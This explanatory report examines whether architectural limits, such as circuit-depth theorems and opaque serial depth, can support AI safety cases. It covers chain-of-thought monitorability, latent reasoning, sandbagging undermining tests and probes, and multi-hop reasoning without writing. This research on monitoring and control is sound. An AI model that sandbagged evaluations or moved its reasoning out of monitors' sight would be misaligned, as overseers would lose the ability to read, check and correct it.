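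Sandbagging can lower a model's test score, but it doesn't change structural facts such as the number of layers. GPT-2's input limit, for example, is in its code, and anyone who reads the code finds the same number whatever the model outputs. Inspection can also help explain a low score. The blue team thought it 95% likely that the model Yew was sandbagging. Inspecting Yew's layers could have shown that many of them passed their input on unchanged, which would have explained why an apparently large model scored like a small one.

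Structural evidence still depends on people being honest, since a developer can misreport the training data. It also stops being independent of the model if any of its premises was established by a behavioural test. The probes in the blind audit, for example, read a model's internal vectors, but the blue team tested them by telling the model to underperform and checking that a probe's reading rose as the score fell. That check assumes that the model responds to the instruction as expected and that the score reflects its ability. Both assumptions are in doubt if the model is sandbagging.

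The argument about GPT-2 and audio assumes that training on web text did not teach the model to interpret sound written out as digits, and this premise is open to the same problem. If the evidence for it is that GPT-2 failed when someone pasted in some digits, the premise rests on a test result and has the same limits. Evidence from the contents of the training data does not depend on the model's behaviour. Which evidence is used makes no practical difference for a 2019 model, but for a model capable of sandbagging it determines whether the structural argument adds anything to the tests.

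## Limits proved from the transformer's design

The strongest structural arguments are mathematical theorems proving that no transformer of a given design can perform some computation, whatever its weights are. Fine-tuning therefore cannot get around the limit, and a model cannot fake it by sandbagging. Such a theorem supplies a bridging premise, which inspecting one system can never establish. Researchers must still check whether a real model meets the theorem's conditions, most of which come from the theory of Boolean circuits.

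### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit turns a string of bits into an answer by passing it through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth corresponds to time, because gates that don't depend on each other can run simultaneously, but a gate can run only after the ones that feed it.

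Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for each input length $n$, and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. The theorems about transformers involve three classes of families. In all three, size may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | the same for every $n$ | NOT, plus AND and OR with any number of inputs |
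| TC0 | the same for every $n$ | as in AC0, plus MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1 |
| NC1 | grows in proportion to $\log n$ | NOT, plus AND and OR with two inputs |

PARITY shows how these circuit classes differ. It is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so flipping any single bit changes the answer. Theorists proved in the 1980s that no AC0 family can compute it. TC0 circuits can, because majority gates allow them to count. NC1 circuits can too, by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, for about $\log_2 n$ rounds on $n$ bits. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe that NC1 contains problems that TC0 does not, but no one has proved it.

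A transformer resembles a very shallow circuit. It has the same number of layers however long the input is, and attention lets each position draw on all earlier positions at once, like a gate with unlimited inputs.

### From PARITY to TC0

Hahn (2020) proved an early limit of this kind in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The clearest version concerns hard attention, a simplification where each attention head copies from the one position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. Such a transformer, with any fixed number of layers and heads, fails at PARITY once the input is long enough. The proof fixes some of the input bits so that every head attends to them. The output then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, but the correct answer depends on all of them.

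Hahn's result for softmax attention, which real models use, is weaker. Changing one bit out of $n$ shifts the network's output by an amount proportional to $1/n$, but it flips the right answer. The confidence of a network with fixed weights in the right answer therefore falls as inputs get longer.

Later proofs covered a whole class of tasks instead of single ones. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a softmax transformer can compute only what TC0 circuits can if it has a fixed number of layers, stores numbers to about $\log n$ bits of precision for an input of $n$ positions, and writes no chain of thought. The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer. Multiplying or exponentiating numbers this short takes a few levels of gates, and averaging over the $n$ positions takes majority gates. Each of these circuits has a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers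 does too, as TC0 requires.

The limit depends on numerical precision. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that if the number of bits of precision stays constant as inputs grow, the limit tightens from TC0 to AC0, which rules out PARITY on long inputs. They also assumed rounding after every addition, as in computer hardware, whereas earlier proofs computed an exact sum and rounded once at the end. Yet when they trained transformers on PARITY, a single layer was enough at the lengths they used. The proof covers only sufficiently long inputs, so it did not predict this result on short ones.

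### One proof in outline

If TC0 is smaller than NC1, there are tasks that no fixed-depth transformer can solve in one pass. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for one such task. The prompt lists, in any order, the links of two separate chains with $n$ points each, and then names a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point.

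1. Suppose that some transformer with a fixed number of layers always gives the right answer in a single pass, for chains of any length. By the simulation described above, a TC0 family can then do the task too.
2. That family could also solve a different problem, which is whether point $t$ comes after point $s$ on a single path. Make two copies of the path and, in each copy, redirect the link that leaves $t$ to the other copy. This produces two chains of equal length. A walk that starts from $s$ in the first copy ends in the second copy exactly when it passes through $t$. (If $t$ is the last point, the answer is yes anyway.)
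3. Shallow circuits can turn any computation that needs very little memory into a question about such a path. One of these computations is multiplying a long list of permutations of five objects and checking whether the objects end up in their original order.
4. Barrington proved in 1986 that shallow circuits can turn every problem in NC1 into a question about a product of permutations of five objects.
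5. TC0 circuits could therefore solve every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, this is impossible, so the transformer in the first step does not exist.

Only the last step uses the conjecture. In August 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* still listed it as an open question whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by some power of the input length. PTIME includes the standard version of NC1, so a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would have settled the question. If the conjecture were false, the limit would disappear, because Li and colleagues also proved that sufficiently wide transformers can compute everything in TC0.

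### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit that does not depend on any unproven assumption. Their task is function composition. The prompt contains $L$ functions written out as tables, and the model has to apply them one after another, each to the result of the one before. Chen and colleagues considered decoders, the type of transformer behind today's language models, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A decoder with $L$ layers cannot do the task whenever

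$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads in a layer, $d$ is the length of the vectors each head works with, $p$ is the number of bits per number, and $n$ is the length of the prompt.

The proof treats stretches of the prompt as people who pass messages. The table needed last comes first in the prompt, and the query comes at the end. Positions receive no information from later ones, so those that hold a table cannot determine which of its entries will matter. A later position has to fetch the entry, but it cannot select the right one until it has the previous result. Each layer allows one round of messages, and $Hdp$ limits the size of each message. The network therefore has too few rounds to complete the lookups unless it is wide enough to carry large parts of the tables forward.

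*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had used a similar argument for one layer and two functions. Some researchers had expected that extending it to several layers would require a breakthrough in circuit theory. Chen and colleagues avoided the need for one by using the fact that positions in a decoder cannot attend to later ones. An encoder, a transformer whose positions can attend in both directions, can do the same task much more easily, with only about $\log L$ layers.

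The limit no longer applies if the decoder has one more layer. It can then solve the task using a number of parameters that grows only as a power of $\log n$. Even a one-layer decoder can solve it if it writes down the $L$ intermediate results.

### Testing the bridging premise

Suppose a developer cited one of these theorems to argue that a model with 60 layers cannot do some dangerous task. The first premise, the number of layers, would be easy to verify, but the bridging premise would be much harder to defend.

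The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, but every real model has a maximum input length. Up to any fixed length, a large enough shallow circuit can compute anything, so a proof that a family of circuits eventually fails does not show that it has failed by a particular length. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) calculates how long a prompt must be before the inequality from Chen and colleagues applies to real models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers, $Hdp$ is 57,344 (28 heads, times vectors of length 128, times 16 bits per number), and the prompt would need about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. Even for a single layer of the same width, the formula requires about $10^{76}$ tokens.

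The theorems also concern exact answers on every input. The proof about two chains shows that a transformer must eventually get at least one case wrong. Ran-Milo and colleagues calculate what one wrong case implies for the average score, and the guaranteed error rate is only

$$\frac{1}{(2n)!\cdot 2(n-1)}$$

With ten points in each chain, that is about one error in $4.4\times10^{19}$ questions. In the earlier notation for inability claims, the theorem shows that the success rate is below $p$ only for $p$ almost exactly 1. A safety case usually has to show that the success rate is close to zero, because a hacker can do harm even if only half of all attempts succeed.

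Chain of thought removes the limit. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, each recording the output of one gate. For each new token, attention looks up the two inputs to its gate, and the small network in the layer combines them. The token then goes back in at the first layer, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

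The chain of thought does have to be long enough. One whose length grows only as $\log n$ adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to $n$ adds much more, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also found. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a length that grows as a power of $n$ is enough to solve every problem in PTIME. A limit on a single pass therefore does not limit what a model can achieve by writing, though it can still matter for what the model computes without writing, which opaque serial depth measures.

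Experiments are consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply permutations of five objects, and only the networks that used a chain of thought did the task well. The others mostly had an accuracy of about 20%, the same as guessing. Kurtulush compared short answers with written reasoning in three pretrained models. With written reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B's score rose from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 4.6 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. These prompts were far too short for the theorem of Chen and colleagues to apply, so the results illustrate the idea behind the theorem but don't test it.

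### Multiplying 1,024 permutations

Depth that grows very slowly is also enough for many of the tasks that fixed depth rules out. For example, a network can track five cups through 1,024 shuffles in far fewer than a thousand steps, although a person following the cups has to apply the shuffles one at a time.

It needs far fewer, because two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. A network can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, which leaves 512 shuffles. The next round leaves 256, and since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, ten rounds leave one.

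Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed how a transformer can do this. Their construction covers every regular language, meaning every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can perform while reading its input once. Following five cups is such a task, because they have only 120 possible orders. For an input of length $n$, the construction needs

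$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5$$

layers, which is 45 for 1,024 shuffles. A 60-layer model has layers to spare, so the theorem that fixed-depth transformers cannot multiply permutations of unlimited length does not prevent it from multiplying these. A version that reuses the same block of layers in every round needs 89.

By the same formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it omits the formula's rounding up.) Merrill and Sabharwal similarly show that 32 layers are enough to decide whether two points in a network of 128 are connected. That construction is less realistic, since it needs $n^3$ blank tokens of working space (about two million for 128 points) and some attention heads that can look ahead.

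Under another widely believed conjecture, slowly growing depth is not enough for some problems in PTIME, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit. But an argument from depth would have to show that the dangerous task is that kind of problem, at a size that matters, and that the model has no chance to write anything down. Nobody has described planning a cyberattack precisely enough to start such a proof.

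### What training finds

All of these results are about expressivity. The 45-layer construction shows that suitable weights exist, but a 60-layer language model trained on web text may not have learned anything like them.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained networks on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and recorded how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed, the best networks followed the theory closely, needing about 4.8 more layers each time the length doubled. The fitted line implies that 1,024 permutations would need about 32 layers, but their deepest network had 24. Width helped much less, as doubling it in six-layer networks added only about seven permutations to the length they could handle. For this task, the theory of expressivity predicted quite well what training could achieve,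 at least in networks trained only on this task.

With a chain of thought, a transformer can compute some things that it may not be able to learn in a way that generalizes to problems longer than those it was trained on. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of learning in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. Their idealized learner sees every example up to some length and picks a simple transformer that fits them all. They proved that, with standard position encodings and a finite alphabet of tokens, this learner can generalize to longer lengths only on problems in TC0, even with a chain of thought.

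Li and colleagues proved that the right weights exist, but it is hard to find weights that keep working as the problem grows. In a long computation, the model must copy long strings and look up the most recent value of something it wrote much earlier. Solutions that work for short texts tend to fail on longer ones.

The result has several weaknesses as a bridging premise. It guarantees failure only for some relation between training length and test length, so a model may still handle problems twice as long as any it has seen. It also concerns an idealized learner and depends on the format of the reasoning. Kraus and colleagues proved that the barrier disappears if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that each memory location gets its own label, and if the model records changes in values instead of the values themselves. A learner can then generalize to simulating any computer program.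 Labels and records of changes also improved results in their experiments, including when they prompted existing models with up to 70 billion weights, and writing a better prompt is well within any reasonable budget $R$.

The training data can matter just as much. Ran-Milo and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that learns the two-chain task by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the right final answer. If enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, the transformer learns to follow the links one by one, a method that also works on longer chains. Without these easy examples, it learns almost nothing, even after training for a time exponential in the length of the chain. An argument that a model could not have learned something may therefore fail if its training data includes easier examples.

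### A misapplied theorem

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, try to derive a much broader limit. They argue that language models, and agents built on them, cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain computational complexity or check whether others have carried them out correctly.

Sikka and Sikka estimate that one forward pass on an input of $N$ tokens, with vectors of length $d$, takes roughly $N^2 d$ operations, regardless of the input's content. In their setup, Llama-3.2-3B always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on 17 tokens. They then apply the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. It implies that with sufficiently more time, a computer can solve some problems that it cannot solve with less. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, where $n$ is smaller than $N$, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate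 in its response".

Sikka and Sikka's conclusion does not follow, although their premise about computation is reasonable and the time hierarchy theorem is correct. They calculate the computation needed to produce one token. A model that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes, and the architecture does not fix that number in advance. Transformers with a long enough chain of thought can solve every problem in PTIME, which includes every yes-or-no problem that takes $n^3$ steps. Those results show only that suitable weights exist, but that is enough to contradict Sikka and Sikka's claim that success is impossible.

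The operation counts do not support the claim for short prompts either. If $n$ is less than 17, a task that takes $n^3$ steps needs at most 4,096 steps, while one pass performs 109 billion operations. Counting operations is also the wrong way to find the limit of a single pass, because the theorems about TC0 show that the limit comes from sequential depth.

Some of their examples confuse a task with one slow way of doing it. They say a model cannot work out how many strings of length $k$ can be made from $n$ tokens, because listing the strings takes about $n^k$ steps. But the answer is $n^k$, which can be calculated without listing them. For multiplying matrices, they count the steps of the schoolbook method, although Strassen published a faster one in 1969.

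Agents can also get around the limit by writing a program. A script that multiplies two matrices takes only a few lines, however large the matrices are, and the processor that runs it does the multiplication. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that developers are combining models with other systems, and that several models together can achieve more than one alone, but their theorem explicitly includes agents. Including them is a mistake of scope, much like citing the 1969 theorem about single-layer perceptrons against networks with more layers.

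The paper also discusses reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It says of whether these models overcome the limit that "intuitively we don't believe they do" and leaves a rigorous analysis for later work. Its first reason is that each step of a reasoning model still performs the same limited amount of computation, which is true but does not limit the total. Its second is that the token budget for reasoning is much too small for many complex tasks.

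The argument about tokens is sound for some tasks. No model will write out all the roughly $6\times10^{16}$ routes through 20 cities, which is how Sikka and Sikka imagine checking that a route is the shortest. But the argument depends on the budget $R$ and on one method of solving the problem. It has to be made separately for each task, for a stated number of tokens and a model with no access to a computer that could run a better algorithm.

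## How much a model can work out without writing it down

A transformer that writes a chain of thought can take as many sequential steps as it has room to write, but people can read what it writes, and AI developers rely on being able to do so. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability to tell what a model is doing as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, and OpenAI has so far relied partly on reading the chain of thought for this. If a model could do the same reasoning without writing it down, reading the chain of thought would not reveal it.

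The argument that models cannot reason at length without writing the steps down is based on the direction in which information moves. In an ordinary transformer, a layer's output can reach higher layers, at the same position in the text or at later positions, but not lower ones. The only way to get a result from the top of the network back to the bottom is to turn it into a token, which the next pass takes as input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long serial reasoning, in which each step needs the result of the one before, has to pass through the chain of thought. It adds that the more severe harms, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, will probably require sophisticated planning and reasoning.

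Written out as a structural argument, with $D$ standing for some number of operations, the claim is:

1. Between one readable token and the next, the system performs at most $D$ operations in a row.
2. Nothing with that limit can do task T within budget R unless it writes out some of the intermediate steps.
3. The system will keep that limit for as long as it is in use.

Therefore, if the system does T, some of its reasoning is in the text.

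This conclusion rules out only that the model can do T without writing down intermediate steps, so the model may still be able to do T if it writes them down. The bridging premise is about the task as well as the network, because it requires that T take more than $D$ operations in a row however the work is arranged.

### Counting the steps between tokens

Counting layers would give a rough value for $D$, but "layer" has no exact definition, and a new design may contain nothing that clearly counts as one. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use circuit depth instead. In their circuits the wires carry numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as an exponential to a single number. The depth of a network that computes the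 function $f$ is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and has size at most some fixed power of the number of weights, and $P$ is any path through $C$ from input to output. Without the size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a circuit, and some networks would appear much shallower than they are.

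Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one set of human-readable points in a computation and the next. To measure it, someone first has to mark those points, which for a language model are normally the tokens of the prompt and the tokens the model writes.

Finding the shallowest circuit is intractable, but any circuit that computes the right function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get one directly from the network's own operations:

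1. Start at a readable output and trace back through the operations that produced it.
2. Add 1 for each operation on one or two numbers. For an operation that combines $n$ numbers, such as a sum, add $\log_2 n$, rounded up, because a circuit can combine them in pairs, round by round.
3. Where several branches feed an operation, count only the deepest.
4. Stop each branch when it reaches a readable point.

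Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a simple nonlinear function (1 step). In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1). The output unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products in pairs (2). The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

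The same method gives a bound of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model with a billion weights, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight version. The larger model has 27 times the weights, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. For a text of $T$ tokens, that bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, without the trained weights. Its bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand, because the program misses some shortcuts.

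### Redwood's version

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a variant in September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of length $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they find a depth of roughly

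$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

Most of this comes from large sums. Each layer has three sums over $d$ numbers, one over about $4d$ and one over the $S$ positions attention can draw on. The 17 covers the factor of four in $4d$, a shorter sum inside each attention head and some individual operations.

For a model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is

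$$60\times(4\times13+17+17)=60\times86=5{,}160$$

Sheffield and colleagues also recounted Gemma 3 1B by hand and got a depth of 1,954. They saved steps by packing two 16-bit numbers into one wire, merging successive small operations into one gate, and running some operations in parallel. The model's depth therefore has three upper bounds: 5,728 from the program, 4,490 from the first hand count and 1,954 from the second. All three are valid, although the last uses more powerful gates. A single figure means little without the counting rules. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both counted the same way.

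Comparisons between designs need similar care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token, and inferred that this design probably reduces depth. But their model had only 28 layers, and they ran the calculation on a 512-token text. Researchers at Google DeepMind later used the same program and got 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B.

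The measure can also count steps that could not be reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales small groups of numbers in every layer. Under Redwood's rules, this rescaling adds 12,200 to the model's depth, although each step works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### Designs that reason without words

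These inaccuracies are small compared with the differences between types of architecture. The table gives the order of growth for a network with $L$ layers and vectors of length $D_v$ on a text of $T$ tokens.

| Design | What it passes on without turning it into words | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | nothing that returns to a lower layer | $L(\log T+\log D_v)$ |
| Recurrent network | a hidden state, from each token to the next | $(L+T)\log D_v$ |
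| Looped transformer | vectors that go through the same layers $k$ times per token | $k$ times one pass |
| Latent reasoning | the final vector, which becomes the next input, for $n$ steps | $n$ times one pass |
| Unreadable memory | stored vectors that later runs read and rewrite | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D_v$ |

In a recurrent network, the longest path can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers, so with 60 layers and 131,072 tokens, the factor in front of the logarithm increases from 60 to 131,132.

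Latent reasoning skips the step of choosing a word. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input. If the 60-layer model above took 1,000 such steps before writing anything, its depth would be $1{,}000\times5{,}160$, or about 5.2 million. No open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000 by Redwood's count.

Memory removes the limit on how much a model can work out without writing it down, because the model can build each stored item from earlier ones. Any new limit would have to count every use of the model since its memory was last empty, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that limit would be too high to reassure anyone.

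Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, looks recurrent because it normally passes a hidden state along the text, but a circuit can get the same outputs by combining many positions in parallel. Its depth is therefore only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's, since depth depends on the function being computed and not on how engineers run it. Sheffield and colleagues say much the same of Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with a related design, though they still find its extra depth somewhat concerning.

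Ordinary transformers get deeper slowly. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights in use. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep splitting it evenly between larger models and more data, depth will grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. A switch to latent reasoning, however, could multiply depth by a thousand in a single release.

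The distinction also affects the budget R. Fine-tuning does not change an ordinary transformer's depth, but someone with the weights can rewrite the software to feed the final vector back in, then train the model to use it. If R includes that much engineering, the limit no longer holds for a model whose weights are public. Similarly, GPT-2 could not process audio until researchers replaced its input layer.

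### Deciding what counts as readable

Every figure so far assumes that people can read the tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to check such an assumption. One is to test whether someone who sees only the supposedly readable points can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what training rewarded. If training rewarded the model for imitating human text at those points, their contents are probably understandable, though less so the more other incentives have shaped them.

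Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into rules that someone can apply before training begins. A point counts as readable if the model learned in pretraining to produce human-understandable output there, its vocabulary has not since gained symbols that people can't understand, and nobody has altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. By these rules, a model that reasons in newly invented tokens is as deep as one that reasons in vectors. But a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because no one can know before training how legible the text will be. A low depth by their measure therefore does not guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

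This decision matters a great deal for DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model released in 2026. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block at once, over up to 48 steps, rather than writing from left to right. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

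*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives two bounds on the model's depth: 608,016 if people cannot read what passes between steps, and 23,571 if they can. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. The higher figure is a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps.

To find out which figure applies, Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors. In one test they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another only tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The tokens kept by the 3% rule were mostly guesses at the final text at or near that position. Many of those kept by the eight-token rule were arbitrary, because the rule kept seven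 other tokens even when the model was almost certain of one, as it often was.

They conclude that the lower figure is reasonable for this model. But Sheffield and colleagues classify it as deep, because no one trained the vectors to correspond to anything people can understand.

When the claim is that a model is unable to do something, Sheffield and colleagues have the better case. The experiment shows that the released model doesn't need the extra information on those tests, but the channel between steps may still be wide. Further training could teach the model to use more of it, and Engels and colleagues themselves warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning might make the vectors much harder to interpret. If the evidence that people can read the vectors comes from a test, the first premise has the same limits as other test results. A developer could avoid some of these problems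 by keeping the restriction on whenever the model runs. Even then, the exact probabilities of the remaining tokens would pass between steps, and these continuous numbers could carry additional information.

### How much depth a dangerous task needs

An upper bound is the right kind of bound for this argument. If the 60-layer model's true depth is 3,000 instead of 5,160, it still cannot do more than 5,160 steps in a row. But the argument also requires evidence that the dangerous task needs more steps than that, and no result gives the number of steps needed for any dangerous task.

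Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. If a widely believed conjecture holds, circuits whose depth grows only as $\log n$ cannot solve every planning problem in this model. This makes it plausible that a shallow network would struggle to plan without writing anything down. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and it does not give the depth needed for any particular plan. Tasks can also need much less depth than they appear to. For example, a 45-layer network can combine 1,024 shuffles by working in pairs.

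Sheffield and colleagues argue from the nature of the tasks. They write that someone plotting to seize power can consider many strategies in parallel but eventually has to develop one and revise it repeatedly. This is a sensible judgement about how plotting works, but they don't give a number of steps.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity about arguments of this kind. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) reports that their shared view so far was that, for a limit on a circuit's depth to be useful, "you have to bound it *very low*". Irving added that a limit in the hundreds would be fake. The post interprets this as hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than a hundred operations in a row.

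Proposed thresholds are hard to compare with these figures. The researcher Fabien Roger has suggested that a system no longer reasons mainly in text if it can perform more than 100,000 operations in a row without producing words, and he estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 in one pass. Redwood's formula gives 8,064 for GPT-3, which has 96 layers, vectors of length 12,288 and room for 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 could run its layers 250 times before crossing the threshold by Roger's count, but only about 12 times by Redwood's.

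Most of the steps in these counts are also levels of addition in large sums, not steps of reasoning. Nobody knows how many steps of reasoning a layer can perform, so researchers have to measure what models can do when answering immediately.

### Combining facts without writing

A common test is the two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", which a model can answer only by looking up one fact and using it to look up another. Models often failed these questions without a chain of thought even when they knew both facts. When they succeeded, they might have been repeating an answer from their training data.

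In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models on invented facts to rule out memorised answers. For example, they taught a model that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. To teach the general method, they also trained the models on worked two-hop questions about 450 other invented families. The models learned the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they could not.

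One possible architectural explanation was that the facts were stored in the wrong layers. A pass goes through the layers in order, so the model has to look up the first fact in a lower layer than the second. If the facts were placed at random, the order would be right about half of the time, but the models did much worse than that. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers of a Llama model and the second facts into higher ones, which didn't help. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the intermediate person in its internal vectors, but that didn't help either.

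Other experiments in the same paper contradicted the basic limit on silent reasoning that this failure seemed to show. The models could combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The earlier failure resulted from how Balesni and colleagues had taught the facts, and they warn against inferring a limit from such artificial setups.

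Newer models do better with facts they learned in pretraining. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, chose combinations of facts that were unlikely to appear together anywhere. For example, answering one three-hop question requires recalling Pushkin's age at death, which US state was that number to join the union, and that state's flower. A model that always gave the most likely answer would score below 5%.

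| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini include a gain from filler tokens, which are meaningless text after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the beginning of the answer and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, which may have understated Gemini's ability. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service showing it, which would overstate its ability.

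Another of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that running out of layers doesn't explain the four-hop results. When the prompt contained tables with all the facts needed, and repeated the problem and tables several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones. So that network has enough depth for four lookups in a row. Its failure on facts from memory probably reflects how training stored them, and training can change that without adding layers.

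In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao put two test questions on Manifold, a prediction site, for models to answer by 2026. The easier question was to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, but Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without.

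Greenblatt concludes that the prediction was wrong. Gemini may have been lucky on the harder question, since it scored 36% on a larger set of similar but somewhat more difficult ones. But if models couldn't do this, the score would be far lower than 36%.

Two or three lookups need only a small part of the depth the architecture allows, so they are consistent with the bound on depth. The mistake was assuming that models would use even less of that depth.

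### Looping the layers

The third premise is that the system's limit stays the same. In September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is a looped transformer, which runs each token through the same layers several times before it produces the next one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the computational depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra's computation is far shallower than a latent-reasoning model's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that running 32 layers twice is no harder to oversee than running 64 layers once, and may be slightly easier because the repeated layers share weights.

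A factor of two can still matter. According to the same post, an earlier study of open models estimated that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long, measured in human working time, without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The study had several confounding factors, and running the same layers again probably adds less than new ones would, so six may well be too high.

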